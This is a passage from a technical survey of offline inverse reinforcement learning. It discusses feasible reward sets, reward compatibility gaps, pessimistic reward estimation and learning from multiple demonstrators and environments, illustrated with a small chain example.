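In a new environment, we want to know the set of rewards that fit the recordings. Lazzati and colleagues showed that partial coverage isn't enough to learn this set, but they defined two sets that can be learned. A reward is surely feasible if it makes the expert optimal under every transition function that agrees with the data, and possibly feasible if it does so under at least one. They prove that these two sets are the tightest learnable bounds on the true set.

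With expert recordings alone, the limits can be very wide. In the chain, every reward that depends only on the state is possibly feasible, because each unrecorded action might lead to the same state as the expert's action, and then every policy would earn the same return. Even the true reward, table A, isn't surely feasible, because an unrecorded action in state 1 might lead straight to state 3, for a return of 9 instead of the expert's 8.1.

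If moves are deterministic, also recording the other two actions in state 1 makes table A surely feasible. Ruling out table B would require data showing that the agent can move from state 3 to 4, move from 4 to 5, and stay in state 5.

Any environment surely has at least one feasible reward, which gives 0 to the expert's actions and −1 to every other state-action pair, treating all of those pairs as negatives. But like the baseline of Smith and colleagues, this reward encodes only which actions the expert took.

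Lazzati and colleagues also provide an algorithm, PIRLO, that accounts for sampling error in the estimated transitions. It can classify a proposed reward as surely feasible, surely infeasible or undecidable from the data. This could be a useful check on a reward trained with sampled negatives, although it works only with finite sets of states and actions.

#### Degrees of fit

*Reward Compatibility* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2025) replaces the yes-or-no test with a gap, defined as the best possible return under a reward minus the expert's return. In the offline setting, unseen transitions make this gap uncertain, so the paper defines robust versions of it. If the chain's data contain only expert recordings, the gap is between 0 and 0.9 for table A and between 0 and 9.9 for table B. Table B's gap is 9.9 if an unrecorded action leads from state 1 straight to state 5.

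A sampled negative that lowers the reward in state 5 from 2 to 0 cuts the largest possible gap from 9.9 to 0.9, even if nobody knows whether the agent can reach that state. This assumes that the sampler has found state 5, so the counting problem remains.

Their offline guarantee requires an amount of data inversely proportional to the frequency of the rarest covered pair. If that pair makes up one step in 10,000, the requirement includes a factor of 10,000. They also prove that the yes-or-no set can't be learned efficiently in large state spaces without further assumptions, even when rewards and transitions are linear in known features. A learner that can explore can learn their gap efficiently in that linear setting. They leave the offline case open, and reward networks are even further from what the theory covers.

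#### Pessimism in a table

The safety condition above compares the learned reward with a true one, but many rewards explain the same expert. Zhao and colleagues handle this by writing each feasible reward in terms of two functions, $V$ and $A\ge0$:

$$r(s,a)=V(s)-\mathbb{E}_{s'}[V(s')]-A(s,a)\,\mathbf 1\{a\text{ is not an expert action}\}.$$

Choosing $V$ and $A$ determines the reward to estimate. The algorithm computes this reward from estimates of the transitions and the expert's policy, then subtracts a penalty that is largest for state-action pairs missing from the data. With high probability, the result does not exceed the reward it estimates at any pair, for every $V$ and $A$ in the chosen class. The algorithm needs no sampler because it uses a table and can lower the reward of every unseen pair directly.

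The number of episodes in their bound grows in proportion to an average concentrability coefficient, much as in ordinary offline reinforcement learning. Lazzati and colleagues object that this analysis requires the expert to be optimal in every state, including states the expert never reaches. As a result, under partial coverage it guarantees only that the expert is nearly optimal, and only if the recorded behaviour is close enough to the expert's. Their own definition avoids this problem by requiring optimality only from the starting states.

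Another way to deal with the many feasible rewards is to average them. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) derives formulas for this average, the centre of the feasible set, that depend only on the expert's policy and the set of states it visits. Averaging removes the arbitrary choice of a reward but adds no evidence about the states the expert avoids.

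#### More demonstrators, more environments

Evidence from other demonstrators can narrow the set of possible rewards. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026), each demonstrator has a declared limit on how far its behaviour falls short of optimal, and a reward must satisfy every limit. Suppose earlier demonstrators visited $n$ pairs between them, and a new one spends a share $\alpha$ of its visits on other pairs. The set shrinks if the new demonstrator's limit is below $\alpha/n$, on a scale where the rewards sum to one. With $n=10$ and $\alpha=0.3$, the threshold is 0.03.

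For example, the new demonstrator rules out the reward that is $1/n$ on every old pair and 0 elsewhere. The earlier demonstrators are optimal under this reward, but the new one falls short by $\alpha/n$, which exceeds its limit. Competent but different behaviour therefore gives some protection against false negatives, because it rules out a reward under which everything unrecorded is worthless. Such behaviour can't show that another behaviour is bad, because each limit is only an upper bound on how bad a demonstrator could be.

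Kim and colleagues also prove that sufficiently varied demonstrators can be enough to recover the rewards under which the optimal policy is optimal, even if no demonstrator is close to optimal. These results assume known dynamics and visit frequencies, so an offline learner would add errors by estimating both.

Demonstrations under different dynamics help make the learned reward reusable. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut et al., 2026) considers rewards that are linear in known features. The dynamics affect which parts of the reward stay ambiguous, so the method chooses the dynamics for the expert's next demonstration. After an initial phase that tries all the available dynamics in turn, its worst-case loss across them falls roughly as one over the number of rounds. In experiments, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations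 than the baselines.

An offline learner can't request these demonstrations, but it can use existing ones from environments that differ in a relevant way. Villin and colleagues prove a similar guarantee for dynamics outside the available set, but with an extra error that more demonstrations don't remove.
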